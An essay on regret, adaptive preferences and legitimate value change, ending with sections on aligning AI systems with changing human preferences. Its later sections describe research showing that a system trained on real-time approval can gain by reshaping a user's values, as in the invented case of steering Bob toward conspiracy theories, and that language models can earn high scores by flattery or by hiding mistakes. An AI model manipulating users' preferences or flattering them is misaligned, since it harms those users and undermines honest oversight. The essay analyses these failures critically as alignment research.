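The philosopher R. Jay Wallace reached a similar conclusion in his book *The View from Here*. In *Replies*, he explains that he takes the strongest kind of regret to be like an intention, in that a person who has it would undo the choice if she could. The young mother can feel pain about what she did at 14, but she can't regret it in this sense without being willing to undo her child's existence.

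Wallace also discusses Bernard Williams's well-known version of the painter Gauguin's life. Gauguin abandons his family to paint in the South Seas, succeeds, and can't wish he had stayed. Williams thought this partly justified the decision after the fact. Wallace replies that Gauguin's attachment to his art prevents him from regretting what he did but doesn't justify it. This seems right, since a burglar who meets his wife in prison may also be glad he committed the burglary, and that doesn't justify it.

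Wallace argues that a philosopher who loves her work at an elite university seems committed to affirming past oppression, because such universities arguably owe their present form to it. He admits this conclusion is hard to accept, and one can resist it, since a decent philosopher might well give up her career to undo a great injustice. But the same problem can arise for a society. If people in the country that flooded its valley have grown up and married in towns beside the reservoir, they may be unable to wish the dam had never been built, however bad the original decision was.

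### Regret after sterilisation

Sterilisation is usually permanent. *Poststerilization regret* (Hillis, Marchbanks and colleagues, 1999) followed 11,232 American women who had the operation between 1978 and 1987 and asked whether they regretted it. It estimated that 20.3% of those who were 30 or younger at the time would express regret within 14 years, compared with 5.9% of those who were older. After adjustment for other differences, the younger women were still 1.9 times as likely to express regret. Among the younger women, regret fell from 22.3% for those whose youngest child was under a year old when they had the operation to 8.3% for those whose youngest was at least eight.

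Newer studies disagree about how much age at sterilisation affects regret. Danvers and Evans (2022), in *Risk of Sterilization Regret and Age*, found regret in 12.6% of women sterilised between 21 and 30 and in 6.7% of those sterilised later. After they adjusted for other factors, only age at the interview made a clear difference, and older women had less regret. But Chiang, Gariepy and colleagues (2026), in *Desire for reversal after tubal sterilization in the United States, 2006–2023*, used more years of the same national survey and found that women sterilised by 30 had twice the odds of wanting a reversal. Danvers and Evans counted women as regretting the operation only if they definitely wanted a reversal or had already had one, while Chiang and colleagues also counted those who probably wanted one. This may explain some of the difference.

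These figures mix different kinds of regret. Chiang and colleagues cite a study in which 34% of people who had read the official consent form still thought the operation was reversible. Anyone who regrets it for that reason made a factual mistake. Others regret it because their lives or values have changed. In a Canadian survey of 844 patients by Rodowa, Waddington and Pudwell, summarised by the physician Rebecca Allen, regret was higher among people who had since started a new relationship. It was also higher when a partner or doctor had mainly made the decision, which suggests that people are more likely to stand by choices they made themselves. But people who regret an operation may also be quicker to say it was somebody else's idea.

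This doesn't mean that doctors should refuse younger women, since about four in five of those in the 1999 study expressed no regret. Even if women whom doctors had turned away regretted it less, that would not show that the refusals were right. Many of them would have gone on to have another child, and by Harman's argument, we should expect a mother to be glad of her child whether or not the doctor was right to refuse.

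### Britain and the European Union

In the 2016 referendum, 17.4 million people voted for Britain to leave the European Union and 16.1 million voted to remain. Ten years later, 29% of voters thought the country had been right to leave and 58% thought it had been wrong (Kellner, 2026, *Ten years after the Brexit referendum*). By October 2026, 59% supported rejoining (Barber, 2026, *Majority of the British public backs rejoining the EU, YouGov finds*).

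Some people who voted in the 2016 referendum have since died, and younger people have reached voting age. Encompass' *The UK and closer ties with the EU* estimates the effects of these changes separately from changes of mind. The last row of the table adds up the effects of deaths and new voters, assuming that everyone else would vote as before.

| Millions of voters | Rejoin | Stay out |
|---|---|---|
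| Voted Remain or Leave in 2016 | 16.1 | 17.4 |
| Have died | −1.8 | −3.2 |
| New voters | +2.5 | +0.5 |
| Voted Leave, would now rejoin | +4.1 | −4.1 |
| Voted Remain, would now stay out | −1.1 | +1.1 |
| Total now | 19.8 | 11.7 |

A lead of 1.3 million for leaving has become a lead of 8.1 million for rejoining, a shift of 9.4 million. Deaths and new voters account for 3.4 million of that shift, and people changing their minds account for the other 6 million, or nearly two-thirds.

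The split depends heavily on how many Leave voters have switched. Encompass uses a YouGov figure of 29%, but More in Common's *10 years on* (2026) found only 18%. At 18%, about 2.6 million Leave voters have switched, the total shift is smaller, and changes of mind explain slightly less than half of it. More in Common's figure may be lower partly because it separately counted people who wouldn't vote or didn't know.

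Much of the switching looks like regret at a factual mistake. King's College London's *The Brexit vote 10 years on* describes a May 2026 survey in which 48% of people said Brexit was going worse than they had expected, up from 28% in an earlier survey. They may want the same things from their government as in 2016 but have learned that leaving didn't provide them. However, 68% of Leave voters still thought in June 2025 that they had chosen correctly (Smith, 2025, *Nine years after the EU referendum*). The part of the shift that comes from new voters isn't evidence that anybody learned anything, because they have no 2016 vote to regret.

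It is also unclear what the new majority wants. YouGov's *What do Britons think of Brexit, 10 years since the referendum?* reports that 55% want to rejoin, but not if Britain has to give up its old exemptions. Britain used to be in the EU but outside the euro and the Schengen passport-free area (Centre for European Reform, 2026). Many voters may simply want to undo the past ten years, and the EU may not offer them that.

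### Wanting less because less is available

People can also avoid regret by no longer wanting what they can't have. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to criticise the idea that a society does well if it satisfies people's preferences. By that standard the fox has lost nothing, and a government could help the poor by teaching them to expect less.

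Elster called these sour-grapes preferences "adaptive", though not in von Weizsäcker's sense, and distinguished them from two healthier kinds of change. The first is deliberate, as when a man who can't afford to travel cultivates a love of walking near home, whereas the fox doesn't notice that he is changing. The second comes from experience. If the fox had tasted the grapes and disliked them, he would still refuse them after somebody lowered the branch, but a sour-grapes preference should reverse once he can reach them.

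One imperfect test of a revised preference is to offer the person the option they couldn't have before. Suppose a woman hoped at 18 to become a nurse, couldn't afford the training, and at 40 says she never really wanted to. If a hospital offers her free training and she takes it gladly, she was probably just coping with having missed the chance. If she declines, not wanting to be a nurse may be her own preference by now, or she may only be too tired to start again.

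In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum described badly malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, India, who had no reliable clean water. They didn't protest, or even consider their conditions unhealthy, until a government programme taught them otherwise. A defender of fixed tastes could say that they had always wanted to be healthy and lacked information. That explanation fits less well for Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala. She knew that men there got better-paid jobs closed to women, and she accepted it as the way things were. Even so, she may have wanted better pay all along and seen no point in asking.

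Nussbaum didn't object to all adaptation. Children who want to fly like birds get over it, and are better off. To say which adaptations are bad, she drew up a list of things that everyone should be able to do and be, including living in good health and getting an education. Critics may fairly ask why her list should overrule what a woman says she wants. Nussbaum answered that the list protects opportunities without forcing anyone to use them, so someone with plenty of food can still choose to fast.

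### Four tests of a change in values

Nora Ammann, an AI safety researcher, looks for a standard that doesn't depend on which values a person ends up with. In *Premise one* (2023), Ammann first argues that values really do change, because people keep meeting situations they have never considered. A child who hates violence might grow up to be a pacifist or come to believe that only a strong state can keep the peace, since the early dislike is consistent with both views.

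Ammann then argues that whether these changes are legitimate depends on how they came about. One man finds jazz boring but suspects he is missing something, so he goes to concerts until he loves it. A woman comes to love jazz because she joined a cult that venerates it and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. They end up with the same taste, but only the man directed the change and could have stopped it at any point. Someone whose video site kept recommending jazz falls somewhere in between.

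This is one of four tests we could use. We could also ask whether the earlier self approves of the change, whether the later self does, or whether both do. Four cases show where each test goes wrong. In the first, a boy of ten hates school, his parents make him go, and at 30 he is glad that he learned to love books. In the second, the girl of 14 wants a baby, has one and loves him. In the third, a lonely man longs to lose himself in a faith, joins a cult and comes to worship its leader. The fourth is the woman who gave up on nursing.

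| | Earlier self approves | Later self approves | Both approve | Acceptable process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School | No | Yes | No | Disputed |
| Motherhood at 14 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Cult | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Giving up nursing | No | Yes | No | Disputed |

Requiring the earlier self's approval is a reasonable safeguard for adults who know what they are being offered. It correctly counts against the woman's resignation, since at 18 she would have hated the idea of losing her ambition. But it also counts against the boy's schooling, and it lets a bigot veto anything that might cure him of his bigotry. It wrongly favours the lonely man's change, since he wanted to surrender his judgement. And it can't be applied to a child born into the cult, who had no earlier values to consult.

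The later self approves in every row, so we can't use her approval to distinguish the school from the cult. The new vampires in Paul's example are all delighted too. Still, we shouldn't ignore what people will come to care about. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, argues that our future reasons sometimes have authority over what we decide now. The boy's parents can point to the pleasure he will get from books, but they need another reason to think that this pleasure counts and the cult member's bliss doesn't.

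Requiring approval both before and after a change would rule out the case of a law student who sets out to become ruthless, succeeds and despises what she has become. But it would still reject the school and accept the cult. It would also accept the girl's decision to have a baby, which Harman thinks was bad. Her love for her son can have full authority now even though it gave her no reason to conceive him. And if the would-be nurse had grown up expecting nothing better than the life she got, she would have approved of it at both ages.

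Only the test of process rules out the changes a cult makes to a lonely man's preferences by depriving him of sleep, cutting him off from his friends and punishing his doubts. But if a legitimate change has to be voluntary, the test also rules out the love of books a boy acquires at school, because nobody asked him whether he wanted to go and he couldn't leave. Good teachers differ from cult leaders in giving people the means to criticise what they are taught, which cult leaders try to take away. Under a better version of the test, then, a process is acceptable if it leaves people more able to notice and correct their mistakes.

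Parenthood is a problem for the requirement that people be able to stop a change in their values partway. A 35-year-old couple who have wanted a child for years can't stop the change once the child is born, but few of us would call their new values illegitimate. So the test has to allow commitments that people can't undo, provided they understand them. We may doubt that a 14-year-old girl understands the commitment of having a child.

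The would-be nurse is the hardest case for the test of process because nobody manipulated her or stopped her from changing her mind. Poverty arguably left her no choice, but a runner with bad knees who comes to love swimming didn't choose his knees either. The difference seems to be that a society could and should have made her training affordable. That is a judgement about what people owe each other, which a purely procedural test was supposed to avoid.

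### What "better" could mean

Moral realists think that some moral judgements are true whatever anyone believes or wants. On their view, a revision is better if it brings people closer to the truth. They would say that when people came to reject slavery, they discovered that it had always been wrong.

The philosopher Sharon Street objected in 2006 that natural selection has strongly influenced what humans value. We care about our children largely because ancestors who did so left more descendants. If moral truths had no part in this, our values would match them only by a remarkable coincidence. A realist could reply that our ancestors survived because they perceived moral truths, but Street thinks a simpler explanation is that certain values helped them have children, whether or not those values were true.

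David Enoch replies by assuming that survival is good, at least to some extent. Natural selection pushed our ancestors towards valuing whatever helped them survive, so their values were roughly right from the start, and later generations could improve them by reasoning. This explains the match, but the assumption that survival is good is itself one of the value judgements in question. A realist can answer that we can't check our eyesight without using our eyes either. That may be enough to defend realism as a theory, but it gives us little help in judging a particular revision, since the cult member also thinks he has discovered the truth.

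Street, a constructivist, holds that a value judgement is true for a person if it follows from that person's other values and the facts. On this view, a revision is better if it resolves a conflict among the person's values by the person's own standards. Pauline Sabin did something like this when she turned against Prohibition because it was harming the young people she had hoped it would protect.

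The main objection to Street's view is that some terrible values may be perfectly consistent. Philosophers often imagine an ideally coherent Caligula, who wants above all to torture people and has no other values that conflict with this. Street accepts that he would have no reason to stop, but replies that the rest of us would have every reason to stop him, and that he would be unlike any human being we know. But proslavery ministers were real, and as Anderson's history suggests, slavery fitted their other beliefs well enough. Unless they had deeper values that conflicted with it, Street has to say that they had no reason to give it up. Christine Korsgaard, another constructivist, tries to avoid this result by arguing that anyone who values anything must value her own capacity to choose, and must therefore value the same capacity in others. Critics mostly attack the last step, since a slaveholder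 can value his own freedom and care nothing for anyone else's.

Pragmatists judge a revision by whether it solves the problem that prompted it. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), the philosopher Philip Kitcher suggested that our ancestors lived in small groups but didn't care about each other reliably enough to keep the peace, and that they invented ethics because its rules made up for some of these failures of altruism. Kitcher later compared moral progress to progress in medicine. Doctors get better at curing diseases without a picture of perfect health to aim at, and a society can likewise overcome one injustice after another without knowing what a perfect society would be like.

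The obvious difficulty is deciding what counts as a problem. In 1831 a Jamaican planter might have said that the problem was rebellious workers and the solution was to execute them. Kitcher replies that something is a problem, or a solution, only if everyone it affects would still see it as one after a conversation in which they corrected each other's factual errors and tried to accommodate each other's wishes. The planter's solution plainly fails this test. But the conversation is as imaginary as ideal reflection, and including everyone is itself a moral requirement that the planter would reject. Kitcher can fairly say that we can see a conversation goes wrong when it leaves people out, even if we don't know how the ideal one would end.

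Inviting people to speak may still not be enough. The woman who gave up on nursing might join the conversation and ask for nothing. The malnourished women Nussbaum met might have done the same before the programme came to their villages. They became much less content afterwards, so a pragmatist who looked only for complaints would have to conclude that the programme had created a problem where there had been none.

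## What an AI system should serve when preferences change

If a developer trains an AI system to keep its users satisfied, the system can score well by giving people what they want or by changing their preferences to match what it provides. The number of satisfied users would be the same either way. The developer could instead score the system against users' original preferences, but then the system would keep serving those preferences after users had good reason to give them up.

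Most developers train against some fixed measure. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers from a language model. The developers use these comparisons to fit a reward function, a rule that gives any answer a score, and then train the model to produce high-scoring answers. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that the fitting usually assumes that a person's own scores stay the same and that any inconsistent answers are due to chance. This assumption poorly describes the participants in the kidney study who kept changing how much weight they gave each fact. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely on preferences instead.

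*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore that instruction and order her fast food. Parfit's Russian nobleman put his wife in the assistant's position when he made her promise not to listen to his older self. Unlike the wife, an assistant trained to maximise Alice's later satisfaction is rewarded for changing her mind, and soothing her worries about her health may be easier than getting her to eat well.

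### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Engineers often describe a machine that makes a series of choices as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the machine acts, the action earns a score, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action. The usual version has one scoring rule throughout. Carroll and colleagues add the person's state of mind, θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and they give each state of mind its own scoring rule, *R*_θ. A step then works like this:

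1. The world is in state *s* and the person is in state of mind θ.
2. The system takes an action, *a*.
3. The world and the person may both change, to *s′* and θ′, with probability *T*(*s′*, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*).
4. The step earns a score, but *R*_θ and *R*_θ′ may disagree about what it is.

The system's total score is the sum of its scores over all steps. The designer has to decide whose scoring rule to use at each step before anyone can calculate the total.

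Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. By his present values, being shown them scores −100. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he scores each showing at +100. Suppose that doing nothing scores 0 and that we use Bob's values at each moment to score that moment:

| Number of steps | Total if the system always shows them | Total if it does nothing |
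|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 |
| 10 | 800 | 0 |

Over more than two steps, a system that maximises moment-by-moment approval will therefore change Bob's values. The same ten steps score −1,000 by his original values. Recommender systems trained on clicks have nearly the same objective, because each click records what a user likes at the time.

Changing someone can be the best strategy even when the gain is smaller than it is with Bob. Carroll and colleagues prove this for cases with two states of mind and an irreversible change. If the person's average score after the change is higher than the best average the system could get without it, then over a long enough period the best strategy is to change her. Suppose a listener gives a music app 5 points a day. Shifting her taste would lose the app 60 points once, but she would then give it 6 points a day. The extra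 point a day makes up for that loss after 60 days.

A system that looked only one step ahead would leave Bob alone, but it would also miss harm that comes later. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now but loses the user's trust over time. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

### Eight choices of whose approval counts

Scoring everything by a person's original values can still reward an AI system for changing that person. Carroll and colleagues give an example adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he isn't pursuing it. If his assistant pushes him into it, he will come to hate being a poet. An assistant that serves his original ambition will push him anyway, and will keep encouraging him while he is miserable.

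They compare eight objectives in all:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step, judging that step | Rewards the system for making people easier to please, as with Bob |
| Final reward | The person at the end, judging everything before | Permits any influence that leaves her approving, and changes Bob even in a single step |
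| Initial reward | The person at the start | Holds her to her first values, and can still make her miserable, as with Derek |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping her develop further, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, provided the system doesn't alter how her values develop | Often leaves the system nothing useful to do |
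| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | Still produces clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set of values that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose the values, and serving them can drive the person away from them |
| ParetoUD | Every set of values she might come to have, each of which must rank the result at least as high as doing nothing | Often only doing nothing passes |

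Carroll and colleagues conclude that each objective either permits influence people wouldn't want or is too cautious to be useful. They class coherent extrapolated volition as a privileged reward. The usual way of training language models is close to the final reward objective, because people judge an answer after reading it. A model can therefore earn a good score by flattering them or hiding its mistakes.

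Initial reward looks best for Bob only because we meet him before he has changed. If the company first measures his values after he has become a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories and will try to win him back if he begins to doubt them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which short AI-generated dialogues reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. A good assistant, judged by the values Bob holds as a conspiracy theorist, would protect him from such a conversation.

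These examples are tiny and invented, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. The failure of eight objectives also doesn't rule out a ninth that works. But Carroll and colleagues make a more general point, that the same numbers can describe influence we would welcome. If the influence is school instead of conspiracy theories, the boy who hated school at ten and was glad of it at 30 gives the same scores as Bob, −100 at first and +100 once he has changed. Any rule that looks only at the scores and at how one state of mind leads to another must treat the two cases alike. To allow school and forbid the conspiracy theories, a designer therefore needs a further test of which changes are legitimate.

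People's preferences about how they change might supply part of that test, though Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't express these preferences directly. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wants are changing, usually in ways the friends find acceptable, without a theory of what would be optimal.

### Norms for a role

We already judge influence partly by who exerts it. A literature teacher is supposed to change what her pupils like to read, but a pharmacist who tried to make his customers want sleeping pills would lose his job. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to treat AI systems similarly. They propose that everyone with a stake in a system negotiate the standards for its role, and that developers align the system with those standards rather than with anybody's preferences. A narrow system would have standards specific to its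 task, while a general-purpose assistant would have to meet an ideal of a good assistant.

This standard works well for Bob. People could agree that a video recommender mustn't steer viewers towards false claims they didn't ask for, and Bob's later enthusiasm wouldn't excuse breaking that rule. The standard also distinguishes his case from that of the boy at school, since changing pupils is part of a teacher's role. For Alice, the standard would need more detail. A good human assistant would probably remind her of what she had asked for, but people could reasonably disagree about whether the assistant should then order the food.

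Standards for acceptable influence are hardest to set for general-purpose assistants, because a user may treat one as a tutor, a doctor and a friend within an hour, and each role permits different kinds of influence. The people negotiating those standards can also be influenced. If AI systems have spent years shaping what they expect of an assistant, they may agree to standards they would once have refused. Somebody must also decide who takes part, because negotiations can exclude the people most affected, as when American politicians negotiated over slavery for forty years without enslaved people.

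Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest dropping the assumption that a single number can represent how much a person wants something. A system could give each option a range of values, or a separate value for each thing the person cares about, and leave some pairs of options unranked. That suits the woman with the inheritance, who at 25 may have no settled preference between touring and saving. The system would have to ask her, and how it asked might affect what she decided.

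### Richer descriptions of values

A good norm for recommender systems may not last long in a company that earns more by breaking it. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) show how this happens with the example of a user who wants meaningful connection with other people. The recommender system measures only her engagement, the company counts daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. Each measure captures less of what she wanted than the one before, so a system that perfectly meets its company's goals can still serve her badly. Edelman and colleagues therefore want to reform AI systems and the institutions around them at the same time.

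Edelman and colleagues think this requires "thick" models of value, which record what people care about and why. A ranking contains no reasons, so if someone puts her career before her relationships, the ranking is the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to pressure. They are nearly as critical of written principles. Suppose a company tells its model to be helpful and a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. The model could give the answers, refuse, or explain the ideas without answering, and the word "helpful" doesn't determine which is right.

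In a method called moral graph elicitation, a language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some might begin with a slogan such as "pro-life" or "pro-choice". The model asks what they think deserves attention in a choice like hers, which may be something that people on both sides care about.

A thick model can also include an account of what makes one value better than another. A new value might correct an error or omission in an old one, or clarify when each of two conflicting values should prevail. Someone torn between honesty and tact might come to think that both matter as forms of respect for the person she is talking to, and use that idea to decide when to be blunt.

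This makes finer distinctions than a count of clicks, and it could detect that a lonely user is scrolling without getting the company she wants. It is less certain to protect Bob. Once he has changed, he can say that he used to overlook how often powerful people lie, and that his new values correct that mistake. To answer him, someone has to check whether the theories are true. The interviewer could also steer people's answers, a danger that Edelman and colleagues themselves see in long conversations between users and AI systems.

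They describe their approach as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. Kanwal and Tran (2026) complain in *Constructive Alignment* that this approach specifies what coherent values would look like but doesn't give developers a way to train a system to respect them.

Edelman and colleagues also want societies to renegotiate rules faster, because technology changes in months and regulators take years to respond. Faster renegotiation would help when a rule is plainly failing. But new opinions can fade, as they did after the weekend in Dallas, so a government that rewrote its rules after every such weekend would often have to change them back.

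### Limits on how a system changes people

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will change what people want, and they try to limit how. In their model, a person has several layers of preference, from passing urges through practical goals and a sense of who she is to general values. Her beliefs are separate from her preferences, and the design of the interface is separate from what the AI does within it. The system tries to improve her well-being over time, subject to five constraints:

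| Constraint | What it requires | Would it protect Bob? |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The system keeps conflict between her layers of preference within a set limit | Not if his new views fit together |
| Reflective endorsement | Looking back at the end, she isn't too dissatisfied with how things went | No, because he is pleased |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences stay close to where a comparison policy would have taken them | Yes, if the limit is strict |
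| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors behind her preferences don't grow | Yes, if someone can tell which claims are false |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it keeps her options open | Only while it is unsure |

Bounded influence has an odd consequence. At each step, the designer measures the gap between what the person wants and what she would have wanted under the comparison policy, then adds up these gaps:

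gap at step 0 + gap at step 1 + … + gap at step *T* ≤ *B*

*B* is the total influence allowed. Suppose an AI tutor raises a student's liking for classical music from 2 to 5 on a ten-point scale, and she would otherwise have stayed at 2. This 3-point gap is added to the total every week. If *B* is 100, the tutor exceeds the limit in the thirty-fourth week, even if it does nothing after the first week. Any lasting change, good or bad, eventually exceeds a fixed limit. Counting only new changes each week would avoid this, but the limit still wouldn't distinguish the music student from Bob.

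Epistemic integrity can distinguish them, because learning to enjoy music doesn't require a false belief. It also separates Bob from the boy at school, who leaves with fewer factual errors than he started with. In their earlier research, Kanwal and Tran found that students' preferences about education sometimes rested on mistaken theories, and that correcting the theories changed the preferences. Most people would accept this kind of influence. But some changes involve no factual mistake, so an assistant that talked the 25-year-old into her year in the monastery would satisfy this constraint.

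Kanwal and Tran don't claim that their five constraints are the only reasonable ones. They leave open how to measure the gaps, how large the limits should be and which policy to compare with. For a tutoring system, the right comparison might be a human tutor. They point out that if someone has an addiction, comparing with no intervention would treat the addiction as the natural course of her preferences. A designer who applies the constraints has to answer these questions, and several of the answers will be judgements about what is good for people.

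### When norms move and assistants lag

An assistant can also do harm by keeping people as they are. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind model a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. As social conditions drift, so do the values that suit them. People follow this drift by learning from experience. But each assistant bases its picture of its user on a running average of her past values, and its influence pulls her back towards that picture.

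When conditions drift at a steady rate, the number of steps by which people trail behind is

lag = (α + λ) / (λ × *w*)

Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast it updates its picture of the user, and *w* is how fast people learn from experience. With *w* at 0.05 and no pull, people are 20 steps behind. If α and λ are both 0.1, they are 40 steps behind, and if α rises to 0.5, they are 120 steps behind. If α stays at 0.1 but the assistant updates faster, with λ at 0.5, the lag falls from 40 steps to 24.

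Tomašev and colleagues also simulated 1,000 people and their assistants. After a very large, sudden change in conditions, a population with weak assistant influence recovered quickly, while one with strong influence stayed badly adapted. People under strong influence kept using their assistants heavily because each person still agreed with her assistant, even though both were out of date.

Much of this follows from the assumption that assistants pull people towards their past, whereas the system in Bob's case pushes him somewhere new. The model also treats the values that suit present conditions as the ones to aim for. In Jamaica in 1831, life was easier for people who accepted slavery, so by this measure Samuel Sharpe was badly adapted. Tomašev and colleagues say they are making no ethical claim and that resisting social pressure can be a moral necessity. Even so, the model gives a precise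 reason to worry about an assistant with a good memory and a fixed idea of its user.

### The case for a fixed target

An assistant that lags behind a person's changing preferences can also protect her. During a war scare or a propaganda campaign that will be over in a month, one that keeps to her earlier values may save her from something she would regret. Tomašev and colleagues accept that strong alignment with a person's existing values provides useful consistency where norms change slowly or not at all.

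Fixed targets are also easier to audit. If a company publishes a rule in January, an outsider can compare the system's behaviour with it in June. If the rule is to serve whatever users have come to value, the company can describe any change in its users as personal growth, and the auditor would have to work out what those users would have valued without the system. Once nearly everyone has used such systems for several years, there may be nobody left to compare them with. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that as AI systems become more capable and widely used, people need a clear public framework for how they should behave.

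A fixed target also removes the simplest incentive for manipulation. If only Bob's original values count, his later approval adds nothing to the system's score. As Derek's case shows, this doesn't remove every harmful influence, but it removes the kind that companies are most likely to profit from.

A target isn't worth pursuing just because it is easy to measure, though. Clicks are easy to count and audit, and targeting them led to the trouble with recommender systems. It is also hard to infer a person's wants from her behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even favouring simple explanations can't rule out that people are acting to frustrate their own preferences. An AI system with a fixed reward function may therefore be committed to serving wants the person never had.

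These arguments give much stronger support to fixed limits on how a system may influence people than to a fixed description of what each person wants. An auditor can check whether a system follows a rule against deceiving users, and the rule leaves users free to change their minds. Similarly, a constitution can make it hard to abolish elections but easy to change the tax rate.

### What the laboratories have published

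OpenAI's current Model Spec, the public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave, roughly follows this division. OpenAI revised it in October 2026 and organised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. A new section of the Model Spec covers how a model should use past conversations and memories to understand what someone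 prefers.

The revised Spec also addresses ideal reflection. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) quotes a passage about a user who wants to send an angry email. The model should consider how she might respond to more information or time to think, and it may raise these points with her, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of her eventual choice as "a decision the user has already made". Yudkowsky gave people much the same advice about their friends. The passage also fits the process view, since discussing the email may help her form a preference about it.

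In Mowshowitz's summary, OpenAI's position is that the AI should warn people when they are making a mistake and then let them make it. For Alice, that would seem to mean reminding her of her earlier request and then ordering the food. This favours her present self over her earlier self, who asked for protection, so the nobleman would not have wanted such an assistant in place of his wife. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

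He contrasts OpenAI's rules with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue. The version published in January 2026 gives reflection a larger role by treating a user's reliance on Claude as acceptable if she would endorse it on reflection. That would rule out much compulsive use, but the model has to estimate what she would endorse, and months of relying on it may have changed that.

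Both companies reject the objective that changes Bob. The Spec warns against optimising for immediate approval, and it defines support for human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. But the companies also have to train models that behave this way, and an auditor who read one conversation at a time could easily miss a failure, because after the first step Bob is getting exactly what he asks for. To catch it, she would have to follow users for months and compare how their wants changed with how the wants of similar people who didn't use the system changed.
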